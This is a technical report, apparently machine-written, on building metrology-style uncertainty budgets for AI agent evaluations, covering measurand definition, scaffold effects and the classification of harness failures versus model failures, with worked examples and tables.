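# Uncertainty budgets that separate harness failures from model failures in AI agent evaluations

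## Agent evaluations and the language of measurement uncertainty

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, editing files or calling other software. An agent evaluation measures how often the agent succeeds. Evaluators give it a collection of tasks inside a sandbox, a computer environment meant to contain its actions, and a program or a second model marks each attempt as passed or failed. The published result is usually a single percentage.

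An attempt can fail because the model wrote the wrong code or because the sandbox died while the model was writing the right code. If evaluators count every attempt without a pass as a failure, both cases score zero. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyzed results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and excluded roughly 27% of trials because of infrastructure errors. An agent that solved 60% of the remaining trials would have scored about 44% if the excluded trials had counted as failures.

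In metrology, the science of measurement, the standard way to handle results from an imperfect instrument is to draw up an uncertainty budget. This is a table that lists every source of uncertainty, puts a number on each, and combines the numbers. To draw one up for an agent evaluation, an evaluator needs to know what the instrument consists of and how to combine the numbers.

### One trial, from instruction to grade

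A trial is one independent attempt by an agent at one task. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a small program. The runner, which schedules the trials, starts a fresh sandbox and installs whatever the task requires. The scaffold, the program that gives the model its context and carries out its actions, sends the instruction over a network to the company that hosts the model. The model replies with an action, such as a command to list the files. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and sends back the output. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or the time runs out. The grader, which may be a set of tests, a script or a judging model, then checks the result and returns a pass or a fail.

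The AI company Anthropic distinguishes a trial's transcript, the full record of messages and tool calls, from its outcome, the state of the environment at the end. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end the transcript by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that checked only the announcement could pass a trial in which the agent booked nothing.

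The harness consists of the sandbox, the tool connections, the link to the model, the runner and the grader. (Many papers use "agent harness" for what this report calls the scaffold.) Any part of the harness can break. *Benchmarks as Software* lists runner failures, provider interruptions, authentication errors, sandbox crashes and setup timeouts, all of which can occur before the agent has produced anything to grade. An expired access key stops the trial at the network link, and a setup timeout can end it before the model receives the instruction. A lost trial is one that a harness fault ends before it has a gradable outcome.

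Other faults still produce a grade and are harder to notice. For example, a test may require a file name that the instruction never mentioned, and so fail a correct repair. Evaluators can catch some of these faults by running a reference solution, a known-correct solution supplied with the task, and checking that the grader passes it. A harness failure is any trial in which a fault in the harness determined the outcome, whether or not the trial received a grade. A model failure is a trial in which the harness worked as specified and the model did not solve the task.

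Timeouts are hard to classify as harness failures or model failures, since a slow machine or a slow model can cause one. *Benchmarks as Software* counted trials that timed out as agent outcomes and graded whatever the agent had left in place; 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed.

### Measurement uncertainty from the beginning

In the late 1970s the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) asked national laboratories how they stated the uncertainty of their results. Almost all respondents wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed on what it should be. A working group drafted a short recommendation in 1980, and seven international organizations expanded it into the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. In 1997 the same seven created the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which has maintained the guide since. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement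 data* (2008), the central text, sets out general rules for evaluating and expressing uncertainty.

The introduction to the current GUM suite, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), defines measurement as an experimental or computational process and allows the measured property to belong to a virtual object or a series of events. The GUM is therefore not restricted to weights and lengths, and a pass rate over sandboxed trials fits this part of the definition. But the definition also requires comparison with a measurement standard, and agent evaluations have no obvious standard equivalent to the kilogram.

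Every evaluation of uncertainty starts from the measurand, the quantity being measured. Its definition must be detailed enough for the accuracy required. If the length of a one-metre steel bar is needed to the nearest micrometre, the definition must include the temperature and pressure, because both affect the length. They can be left out if the length is needed only to the nearest millimetre.

The measurand is seldom read directly off an instrument. One calculates it from other quantities, and the formula for doing so is the measurement model:

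Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

Here Y is the measurand and the X's are the input quantities. UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation body for laboratories, gives the example of a flagpole's height. An observer stands at distance d from the pole and measures the angle Φ up to its top, so the height is h = d tan Φ. With d = 7.0 m and Φ = 37°, h is 5.275 m.

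*An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) defines error as the measured value minus the true value. Since the true value is unknown, the error usually is too. Uncertainty describes the state of our knowledge, and NIST's *Measurement Uncertainty* quotes the GUM's definition of it as a parameter that describes the spread of values one could reasonably assign to the measurand, the quantity being measured. A result with a large uncertainty may still happen to be almost exactly right. When metrologists express an uncertainty as a standard deviation, they call it a standard uncertainty, written u.

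Some errors have a known cause and direction. If a kitchen scale reads 20 g when empty, the cook subtracts 20 g. Under the GUM, a laboratory likewise corrects its result for every recognized significant systematic effect, then includes in the budget only the remaining uncertainty about the size of the correction. The GUM advises against widening the stated uncertainty to cover a bias instead of correcting the result, except in very special circumstances. No formula can account for an effect that nobody has recognized, so it gets neither a correction nor a line in the budget.

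A Type A evaluation, one of two ways to quantify a source of uncertainty, uses the statistics of repeated observations. In a UKAS example, five thermometer readings of 23.0, 23.4, 23.1, 23.6 and 22.9 °C have a mean of 23.2 °C and a standard deviation s of 0.29 °C. The standard uncertainty of the mean of n independent readings is s/√n, which here is 0.29/√5 = 0.13 °C. Agent scores also vary between repeated runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), an agent scored 0.733 on 15 tasks and 0.867 when the researchers ran the identical configuration again, a difference of two tasks.

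A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification, older data or informed judgement. Often such information amounts to a pair of limits. The thermometer displays tenths of a degree, so a reading of 23.4 could stand for anything between 23.35 and 23.45, and nothing favours one value in that range over another. The matching probability distribution is flat between the limits and zero outside them, which is why metrologists call it rectangular. If its half-width is a, the average squared distance from the centre is

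(1/2a) ∫ x² dx, taken from −a to a, = a²/3

and the standard uncertainty is the square root of this, a/√3. For the display, a is 0.05 °C and u is 0.029 °C. Where values near the middle are likelier than values near the limits, a triangular distribution may suit better, and the divisor becomes √6.

Type A numbers are not automatically more trustworthy than Type B numbers. A standard deviation estimated from ten normally distributed readings itself has a relative uncertainty of 24%. The letters indicate only how someone arrived at a number, not whether the effect is random or systematic. If an effect varies from reading to reading, the scatter of the readings already includes that variation, so a separate Type B line for it would count it twice.

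Some inputs affect the result more than others. The sensitivity coefficient c of an input is the change in the result per unit change in that input, formally the partial derivative ∂f/∂X. UKAS also finds c by changing an input and dividing the change in the result by the change in the input. Changing d by 0.1 m changes the height of the flagpole by 0.075 m, so c is 0.75. Changing the angle by half a degree changes the height by 0.096 m, so c is 0.192 m per degree. This method is useful for agent evaluations, where no equation links a sandbox's memory limit to a pass rate, but an evaluator can change the limit, hold everything else fixed and measure the change in the score.

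Multiplying each standard uncertainty by its sensitivity coefficient puts all of them in the units of the result. If the inputs are independent, their contributions combine in quadrature, meaning as the root of the sum of squares:

u_c = √(c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + … + c_N²u_N²)

For the flagpole, the distance contributes 0.043 m to the uncertainty, the angle 0.055 m and the scatter of repeated measurements 0.050 m. The combined standard uncertainty u_c is 0.086 m, below the plain sum of 0.149 m, because independent errors partly cancel.

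Errors with a common cause need not cancel. For each pair of related inputs i and j, the sum under the root gains a term 2cᵢcⱼu(xᵢ, xⱼ), where u(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the covariance, a measure of how much the two vary together. The GUM illustrates this with ten resistors wired in series, each calibrated against the same standard resistor, whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohm. If the standard is off, all ten calibrations are off in the same direction, and the uncertainty of the chain is 1 ohm. Treating the ten as independent would give 0.32 ohm. Similarly, when an outage at a model provider affects forty trials in one afternoon, the resulting errors share a cause and are not independent.

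Finally, most users want an interval, which they can get from the expanded uncertainty U = k·u_c, where k is the coverage factor. With k = 2, the interval from y − U to y + U has about a 95% probability of containing the measurand, provided the combined distribution is close to normal. The flagpole's height is 5.28 m ± 0.17 m.

### A budget for a 10 kg weight

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), which JCGM also maintains, defines an uncertainty budget as a statement of a measurement uncertainty, its components, and how they are calculated and combined. A note adds that the budget should include the measurement model, the estimate and uncertainty of each quantity in the model, the covariances, the probability distributions, the degrees of freedom (roughly, how much data stands behind each estimate), the type of each uncertainty evaluation, and any coverage factor.

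UKAS works through the calibration of a 10 kg weight. The laboratory compares the unknown weight three times with a standard weight whose certificate gives its mass as 10,000.005 g. On average the unknown weight is 0.020 g heavier, so its mass is 10,000.025 g. Six sources of uncertainty remain, and each adds directly to the result in milligrams, so every sensitivity coefficient is 1.

| Source of uncertainty | Size (mg) | Distribution | Divisor | Standard uncertainty (mg) |
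|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the standard weight | 30 | Normal | 2 | 15.0 |
| Drift of the standard since calibration | 30 | Rectangular | √3 | 17.3 |
| Rounding of the display | 10 | Triangular | √6 | 4.1 |
| Non-linearity of the balance | 3 | Rectangular | √3 | 1.7 |
| Air buoyancy | 10 | Rectangular | √3 | 5.8 |
| Repeatability | 5.0 | Normal | 1 | 5.0 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | | | | 24.6 |
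| Expanded uncertainty (k = 2) | | | | 49 |

Only the repeatability line comes from a Type A evaluation in this laboratory. Ten earlier comparisons had a standard deviation of 8.7 mg, and dividing this by √3, because there are three new comparisons, gives 5.0 mg. The standard's calibration certificate gives an uncertainty of 30 mg at k = 2, so the divisor for that line is 2.

Squaring the entries in the last column gives each source's contribution to the combined variance. The standard weight, through its calibration and drift, accounts for 87%, and repeatability for about 4%. Repeating the comparison many more times would therefore reduce the combined uncertainty only from 24.6 mg to about 24.0 mg. An estimate based only on the scatter of the three readings would have been 5 mg, a fifth of the combined figure. An agent evaluation that reports only the spread between runs can likewise understate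 its uncertainty if its graders or time limits are the larger source.

### An invented evaluation of 500 trials

To see the method at work on agents, take an invented evaluation with 100 tasks and five attempts at each.

| Quantity | Count |
|---|---|
| Trials started | 500 |
| Trials lost to crashes | 25 |
| Trials graded | 475 |
| Trials passed | 285 |
| Trials graded as failed | 190 |

The pass rate is 285/475, or 60.0% of graded trials. Dividing by all 500 trials gives 57.0%, which counts every crash as a model failure. The 25 lost trials are visible in the log, but the 190 graded failures may include less visible harness failures, such as correct solutions that a faulty test rejected. Some of the 285 passes may also be mistaken.

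A simple measurement model for this evaluation has the same additive shape as the one for the weight:

Y = p + δ_lost + δ_limits + δ_grading

The observed pass rate p is 60.0%. Each δ is a correction, in percentage points, for one way the harness may have changed the score, whether through lost trials, faulty tasks or graders, or limits on time, memory and tools. A correction may well be zero but still usually has a nonzero uncertainty, and it gets a line in the budget either way. The five attempts per task support a Type A evaluation of the scatter in p, but the corrections will often need Type B evaluations, because repeating a trial with the same broken test repeats the fault.

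### How far evaluators have used such budgets

Searches of preprints and the wider web up to December 2026 found no published GUM-style budget for an agent evaluation. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents curate knowledge about fruit-fly genes, notes that several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA and OSWorld, report single scores without even formal confidence intervals. It attributes this to expense, since each task can require a long run of paid model calls. The researchers resampled the genes in their finished results and recomputed the score each time, which gives a Type A estimate without the expense of new trials.

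Interest in measurement predates the current problems with agent benchmarks. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) called for a discipline of "model metrology", by which they mainly meant building tests that predict how a model will perform in use. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, came closer to metrology in the laboratory sense. They observed that some models' answers vary even with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, so they repeated question-answering benchmarks about compass directions and used the repeats to put an interval around the mean score.

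The studies most similar to an uncertainty budget divide the variance of scores among its causes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) divides it among models, tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks over 30,859 trials, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes 53.9% of the score variance among genuine attempts to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. These methods can detect only causes that varied in the data. A GUM budget can also include constant errors, such as a grader that rejects the same correct answer in every run, which lowers the score without adding variance between runs.

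*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators report which sources of uncertainty they considered, including sampling and variability in graders and models, which they left out, and why. This list would supply the first column of an uncertainty budget. The proposal also asks evaluators to report which estimators they used, but it does not prescribe how to combine the components into one figure.

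*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) combines the layers of an evaluation by treating an agent score as the product of a pipeline in which each layer has its own validity. For five widely used benchmark configurations, it finds that nobody has assessed the judgement layer, which contains the grader, in a form its model can use. The paper advises evaluators to report that gap rather than "manufacture a number". This is a fair warning for Type B entries in an uncertainty budget, because the GUM allows judgement but expects it to rest on comparatively reliable information, and for many graders almost no such information exists. For benchmarks with fixed, rule-based graders, the paper also leaves open the harder question of whether the rule captures the capability that the benchmark's designers had in mind.

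## What an agent score is meant to measure

A reading can be wrong only in relation to the measurand, the quantity someone intends to measure, and an instrument can respond to a different quantity. In an example from JCGM's vocabulary, connecting a voltmeter to a battery can lower the voltage between the battery's terminals. Someone who wants the voltage of the unconnected battery therefore has to calculate it from the internal resistances of the battery and the meter.

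A language model on its own cannot edit a file or run a test, so evaluators connect it to a scaffold, which affects how well it does. That effect is an error if the evaluator wants to measure the model alone, but part of the result if the evaluator wants to measure the model and scaffold together.

### Three possible measurands

The invented evaluation had 285 passes in 475 graded trials, or 60.0%. This figure could be an estimate of at least three quantities.

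The narrowest quantity an agent score can measure is the pass rate of the model with a given scaffold under stated limits, such as time and memory. Someone choosing a product to use without modifying it would want this number. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured it for three coding scaffolds. Two accepted a cap of 40 turns, but the third, OpenCode, had no such setting. Vats and Golev left the difference in place because they regarded a scaffold's own budget controls as part of the scaffold.

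An evaluator may instead want the model's pass rate with its best scaffold, which is closer to what a skilled user could get out of it. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR treats its published results as lower bounds because better elicitation could raise them. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it evaluated and less on the rest, so some results may be further below the model's best than others.

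The broadest of the three is the model's ability to solve the task when given all the time, memory and retries it can use.

Suppose that in one of the 190 failed trials, the model found the bug and wrote the right fix, but left a bracket out of the tool call to save the file. The scaffold could not parse the call and stopped, so the bug was still there when the grader checked.

If the measurand is the model with this scaffold, the trial is a model failure and the score needs no correction, because the harness worked as specified and the model and scaffold together did not solve the task. The trial would count even if the scaffold's parser had a bug that other scaffolds lack, since anyone using this scaffold would encounter the same bug.

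If the measurand is the model with its best scaffold, the classification depends on what a better scaffold would have done. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex CLI retries after a malformed action, whereas OpenCode has no external fallback. If the best scaffold would have retried and the model would then have supplied the bracket, the recorded failure is an error that lowers the score by 1/475, or 0.21 percentage points. With the limits removed, the trial is a genuine failure only if the model could not have completed the repair in any number of attempts.

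Under these two broader measurands, the scaffold is part of the measuring instrument rather than the thing measured, so the score can be wrong even if nothing in the harness broke.

Similar events can be common with one scaffold and absent with another. Zhang and colleagues searched 400 trials per scaffold for responses from one model, Kimi K2.7, that announced an action in the reasoning but contained neither a tool call nor visible text. Such responses occurred in 40.5% of trials with Pi CLI, 6.75% with Codex CLI and none with OpenCode or DeepAgents. Scores were about 12 out of 100 with Pi CLI and Codex CLI, 59 with DeepAgents and 70 with OpenCode, but the missing actions explain little of this difference. Within Pi CLI, and within Codex CLI, trials with a missing action scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so correcting for them would add about half a point at most.

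The broader measurands are also harder to estimate. A best-scaffold score is in principle a lower bound, because an untried scaffold may do better. In practice it can also be too high, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that chance has raised. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with three scaffolds on 445 software-repair tasks. The three pass rates were within 0.2 points of one another. In an unchanged rerun, OpenCode was 3.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, and someone with only the second run would have reported a winner. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of trials and reporting its score on new ones.

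Every real trial has limits, so measuring ability without limits requires extrapolation. One approach is to relax a limit and see what changes. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found that 34 OpenCode trials ended when a response reached the length cap, and 33 of them failed. They then reran every task on which this had happened in any first-round OpenCode trial, 73 in all, twice with the old cap and twice with a larger one. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, a suggestive difference that chance could still explain (p = 0.076). Liu and Han count trials that end at a cap as part of what the scaffold delivers. This is correct for the given-scaffold measurand, but an evaluator measuring ability without limits would have to treat the 33 failures as possible errors.

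A deeper difficulty is that no model acts without some scaffold. Nobody has a formula for subtracting a scaffold's effect from a score, as there is for a voltmeter's effect on the circuit it measures. *Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations should be grounded in an explicit theory of capability. A claim about a model's ability apart from any scaffold needs such a theory more than the other two claims do, because no trial can reproduce the conditions it refers to.

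### Uncertainty in the definition

Reports often say that a model scores 60% on a benchmark without specifying the scaffold. But the score depends on the scaffold, so the model has no single true score, much as a disc that is not perfectly round has no single true diameter because its width varies with direction.

JCGM calls the resulting component definitional uncertainty, the part of a measurement's uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the measurand's definition. It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand. Better instruments and more readings do not reduce it, but a more detailed definition can. For example, the machinist could ask for the average width or the width along a marked line.

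Under the VIM, people are expected to define the measurand so that definitional uncertainty is negligible beside the other components. Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements* that, according to the GUM, this is not always practicable. They study measurements in which a trained machine-learning model replaces the usual formula, for example to estimate how much charge a battery holds. Training leaves some uncertainty about the formula itself, which they relate to definitional uncertainty. When they cannot make it negligible, they add it to the budget and combine it with the other components by simulation. They note that the root of the sum of squares is an established alternative.

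An evaluator who does not want to tie a score to one scaffold can do the same, with a budget line for the choice of scaffold. To estimate the size of that line, the evaluator needs to know how much scores vary between scaffolds.

### Experiments that vary the model and the scaffold

In a crossed experiment, researchers run several models with several scaffolds on the same tasks, so they can change the model or the scaffold while holding the other fixed.

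In the broadest such experiment, reported in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 8 models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. They tested each model in two configurations, 16 in all, using Terminus-2, a scaffold that works with every model, and the model vendor's own scaffold: Codex for the GPT models, Claude Code for Claude and Gemini CLI for Gemini. They then fitted a statistical model in which a score is the sum of a benchmark's difficulty, a model effect and a scaffold effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model effects spanned 0.451 and the scaffold effects 0.087, a ratio of about 5 to 1.

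The ratio depends heavily on which models were included. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, has the lowest model effect. Without it, the remaining model effects span 0.237 and the ratio falls to less than 3 to 1. The scaffold figure of 0.087 is the difference between the two extremes, Codex and Terminus-2. Only the three GPT models ran with Codex, so the figure is roughly the average advantage of Codex over Terminus-2 for those three models. The fit also assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount to every model that uses it.

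A smaller test by Shi and colleagues, on 82 difficult tasks with newer models, makes that assumption look doubtful. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks with Codex and 19.5% with Terminus-2. GLM 5.2 did slightly better with Terminus-2 (9.8%) than with Claude Code (8.5%). However, the GLM difference is a single task, and each configuration attempted each task only once.

Vats and Golev also found small differences between scaffolds. They ran two models with three scaffolds each on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest gap between scaffolds for the same model was 8 points, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18. Fifty tasks are too few to tell whether the choice of scaffold has no effect or a substantial one. The scaffolds did differ clearly in how many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) they used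 per solved task, by a factor of about 40.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger differences when they paired each of four scaffolds with each of four models and ran each task four times. They collected 52,168 trajectories, or records of individual trials, including some from reference systems. The table gives the mean scores of two of the models on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 software repairs, and on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts.

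| Scaffold | DeepSeek V4 Flash, SWE-bench-45 | MiniMax M3, SWE-bench-45 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, LOCA-Bench | MiniMax M3, LOCA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 31.1 | 31.1 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| OpenCode | 32.2 | 62.8 | 31.0 | 21.0 |
| Pi CLI | 35.6 | 52.2 | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Codex CLI | 36.1 | 30.6 | 50.7 | 87.0 |

On the software repairs, MiniMax leads DeepSeek by 30.6 points with OpenCode and trails it by 5.6 points with Codex CLI. If a leaderboard used only one of these scaffolds, its ranking of the two models would depend on which one it used. The 5.6 points amount to ten trials out of 180, so MiniMax's deficit with Codex CLI is less certain than the loss of its large lead. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax is instead behind with OpenCode and far ahead with Codex CLI.

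### Small averages and large differences for particular pairs

It may seem that Shi and Zhang cannot both be right about how much scaffolds matter. They can, because an average over models hides differences that point in opposite directions. Write the score of model m with scaffold h as

y_mh = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

Here μ is the overall mean, α_m is how far the model is above or below it on average, and β_h is the same for the scaffold. The interaction γ_mh is what remains: how much better or worse this pair does than its two averages predict. By construction, the interactions sum to zero over the models and over the scaffolds. For one model, the difference between scaffolds h and k is

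(β_h − β_k) + (γ_mh − γ_mk)

The second bracket averages to zero over all models, so a small average difference does not limit how large the difference can be for a particular model.

For example, Liu and Han compared two scaffolds, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, using seven models on 45 difficult repair tasks. OpenCode trailed by roughly 2 to 7 points on five of the models, led by 2 points on Claude Opus 5.5, and led by 14 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On average it trailed by 1.1 points, with an interval that included zero. Most of the individual differences are too small to be reliable on 45 tasks, since repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as many as changing the scaffold did. OpenCode led on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in both runs, and the 90% interval for its 14-point lead was 7 to 23 points. On the larger set of 445 tasks, OpenCode clearly trailed with Qwen3.8-27B, by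 8 to 9 points.

Interactions can also cancel out across benchmarks. *Harness or Model?* (2026) found no clear average advantage for vendors' own scaffolds over a neutral one on 80 private coding tasks, but with Claude Opus 4.8, which scaffold did better depended on the kind of work. The paper cautions that its result does not show that the scaffolds are equivalent.

In a preregistered study, Starace tested whether the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. He compared three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require browsing and reading files. The scaffold's effect varied significantly by model. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7.

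The 28-point gap excludes trials affected by a software defect in the connection to the model's provider. Counting those trials as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, because the defect mostly hit the two scaffolds that otherwise did better. On the easier questions, excluding the affected trials reduced Opus's gap from 13 points to 3. A harness fault can therefore hide a real scaffold effect or create a false one. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools.

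The usual comparison of whether the model or the scaffold matters more does not measure the interaction between them. One can make this comparison by computing how much scores vary across scaffolds for each model and across models for each scaffold, then comparing the two averages. The interaction adds the same amount to both averages, so, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) notes, which is larger depends only on the main effects α and β. *MedicalHarness* measures how much scaffolds matter in total as the share of total variation due to the scaffolds' averages and the interaction combined.

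Suppose someone reports a score for MiniMax M3 on SWE-bench-45 without naming the scaffold. If we take the 8.7-point span from Shi and colleagues as the full range of possible values, a rectangular distribution has a half-width of 4.35 points and a standard uncertainty of 4.35/√3 = 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues measured scores from 30.6 to 62.8 for this model, which gives a half-width of 16.1 points and a standard uncertainty of 16.1/√3 = 9.3 points. Using the 8.7-point average effect would therefore understate the definitional uncertainty almost fourfold. Even the 9.3-point figure is a Type B judgement, because other scaffolds could produce scores outside the range of the four tested.

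### Writing a measurand statement

Naming the model and the scaffold, with their versions and settings, removes most of this uncertainty, so Vats and Golev recommend treating the pair as the unit of comparison. Naming the pair can still leave several details unspecified.

A statement of what an agent score measures should specify the statistic. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, MiniMax M3 with OpenCode had a mean score of 62.8 on SWE-bench-45, but it solved 82.2% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts. Both results are legitimate, and they differ by 19.4 points. The statement should also specify the tasks and their weights, what counts as a pass, the limits on each trial, and whether the score is meant to describe the harness as it behaved or as it should have behaved. Without that last detail, it is unclear whether a crash calls for a correction.

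For the running example, the statement could be:

> The measurand is the probability that a single attempt by model M with scaffold S produces a correct solution to the task as the instruction describes it, averaged with equal weight over the 100 listed tasks. The model and scaffold have fixed versions and settings. Each attempt has one hour, two processor cores and 4 GB of memory, and the harness works as specified.

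This statement determines how to treat each kind of failure. The tool call with the missing bracket is a model failure, and so is a trial in which the agent had its full hour and did not finish. A sandbox crash is not a model failure, so the score may need the correction δ_lost. If a sandbox provided less memory than the promised 4 GB, the effect belongs in δ_limits. A test that rejects a correct solution belongs in δ_grading, because the statement defines a pass as satisfying the instruction, even if the grader rejects the solution.

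The statement applies only to these 100 tasks. A score meant to generalize to similar tasks has a different measurand, and its uncertainty must include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

With the scaffold fixed, the evaluator can judge the remaining definitional uncertainty negligible and enter 0.0 points in the budget. A reader who wants to use the 60.0% as a score for model M with any common scaffold needs an extra term, δ_scaffold. Its estimate is zero because nobody knows whether another scaffold would raise or lower the score. The largest gap that Vats and Golev observed within a model was 8 points. If the reader takes that as the limit in either direction, the standard uncertainty is 8/√3 = 4.6 points.

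## Deciding whether the model or the harness caused a failure

A measurand statement defines which events count as model failures, but it doesn't identify which event occurred in a particular trial. In the invented evaluation, 190 trials have the same fail grade, and in some of them the agent may have been working in a broken sandbox.

An evaluator can sort failed trials with four checks, in order of increasing effort. The first is the exit status, which shows how the trial ended. The second is whether the trial left a state that the grader could mark. The third is the transcript, which shows what the agent did and what its tools returned. If these reveal a fault but not whether it affected the result, the evaluator can rerun the trial with and without the fault.

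It is safest to check for harness faults before attributing a failure to an agent. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. In the benchmark, one agent builds a customer-support agent from company documents, and the built agent then handles support tickets. A program first sets aside failures caused by infrastructure or provider errors. It then attributes each remaining failure to the builder if the support agent lacked a rule it needed, and otherwise to the support agent. If the infrastructure check came last, a ticket that failed because of a network error would count against a support agent that had all its rules.

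### What the exit status can settle

The exit status is the runner's record of why a trial ended. *Benchmarks as Software* used a whitelist of exit statuses, keeping only passes, completed wrong answers and agent timeouts. A whitelist keeps unfamiliar error codes from counting against the model, but it can also discard model failures, such as a crash that the agent caused.

*MultiVerse* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, instead classifies the ways a run can end by whether the agent could have avoided them. When the provider, container or grader fails temporarily, the benchmark retries the run and does not score the failed attempt. It counts refusals, malformed output, tool calls that the scaffold cannot parse, context overflow and exhausted budgets as failures. The table applies a similar division to the measurand of the invented evaluation.

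| What the records show | Outcome class |
|---|---|
| Setup failed before the agent could act | Lost trial |
| A provider outage or runner crash ended the trial | Lost trial |
| The agent finished, but the grader crashed | No grade yet |
| The agent used up the time or memory it was promised | Model failure |
| The agent refused, or the scaffold could not parse its output | Model failure |
| The agent damaged its own sandbox | Model failure |
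| Normal stop, wrong result, all services working | Model failure |
| Normal stop, wrong result, a service offline | Harness failure, if the fault decided the outcome |

A grader crash doesn't always invalidate a trial. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests coding agents that start from the state another agent left, reruns the grader on the saved final state where possible and otherwise repeats the whole trial.

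An exit status such as a timeout may reveal little about what caused the failure. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of agent failures, Claude Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of trials with the scaffold Terminus-2 and in 12–13% with each of three other scaffolds. The tasks were not identical, because the test environments adapted during the study, but a difference this large suggests many of the timeouts depended on the scaffold. These timeouts still count as model failures if the measurand is the model with Terminus-2.

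Some timeouts are harness failures under any measurand. Shi and colleagues found four tasks in the GAIA2 benchmark where the adapter, the code connecting the benchmark to their harness, never triggered the events the grader was waiting for. Every trial of those tasks timed out, whatever the agent did. The whitelist in *Benchmarks as Software* would have kept these trials as agent outcomes.

### Valid completion rate

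The second check is whether the trial handed over a state that the grader could mark. Zhang and colleagues combine it with the exit status in one figure, the valid completion rate (VCR). For repetition r of task i, let N equal 1 if the agent terminated normally, and let V equal 1 if the evaluator received a usable submission or final state. Otherwise each is 0. With T tasks and R repetitions of each,

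VCR = (1/TR) Σ N_ir V_ir

A handover can be valid whether or not the answer is correct. On SWE-bench-45, a set of software repairs, a valid handover is a patch that the evaluator can apply to the code, even if the patch fixes nothing. On AgentSkillOS, where agents produce documents and other files, it is a new file in one of the locations specified in the task.

Valid completion and success can differ widely, as they do in the Kimi K2.7 trials that Zhang and colleagues searched for missing actions. Those trials come from ClawMark, a set of 100 simulated office tasks that each last several days and award partial credit.

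| Scaffold | Mean score (0–100) | Valid completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 11.96 | 100% |
| Pi CLI | 11.93 | 99.25% |
| OpenCode | 70.36 | 88% |
| DeepAgents | 58.65 | 53.25% |

With Codex CLI, every trial ended normally and received a score, but the scores were very low. ClawMark counts a handover as valid as long as the grader returns a finite score, so an agent that stopped immediately without doing anything could also reach 100% valid handovers. With DeepAgents, nearly half of the trials did not complete validly, but those trials still contributed 17.43 of the 58.65 points because the agent did useful work first.

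On SWE-bench-45, 25 trials fixed the bug and then ended abnormally, so an evaluator who discarded every trial without a valid completion would throw away real successes. A perfect valid-completion rate doesn't rule out failures either. DeepSeek V4 Pro with its own scaffold completed all 180 trials validly but left the bug unfixed in 53 of them.

The valid completion rate is more useful for deciding where to look. MiniMax M3 with Codex CLI scored 36.44 on AgentSkillOS, but only a little over a third of its trials completed validly, and those averaged about 95. Almost all of the lost score came from trials that ended abnormally or left no file in the right place. An investigation of that score should start with how the trials ended and what files they left. For Kimi with Codex CLI on ClawMark, it should start with the transcripts instead.

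A low valid completion rate does not by itself show that the harness was at fault. On SWE-bench-45, Codex CLI had a valid completion rate of 98.33% with Qwen3.6 and 39.44% with Kimi K2.7, on the same tasks under matched conditions. Much of the loss with Kimi must therefore depend on how that model and that scaffold work together. If the measurand is defined for the model and scaffold together, that loss belongs in the score.

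In the invented evaluation, 25 of the 500 trials left nothing to grade, so the rate is at most 475/500, or 95%. It would be lower if some of the graded trials had ended in a timeout.

### Silent faults

A silent fault is a harness fault that the exit status does not reveal. The agent stops normally, the grader runs, and the trial receives an ordinary grade.

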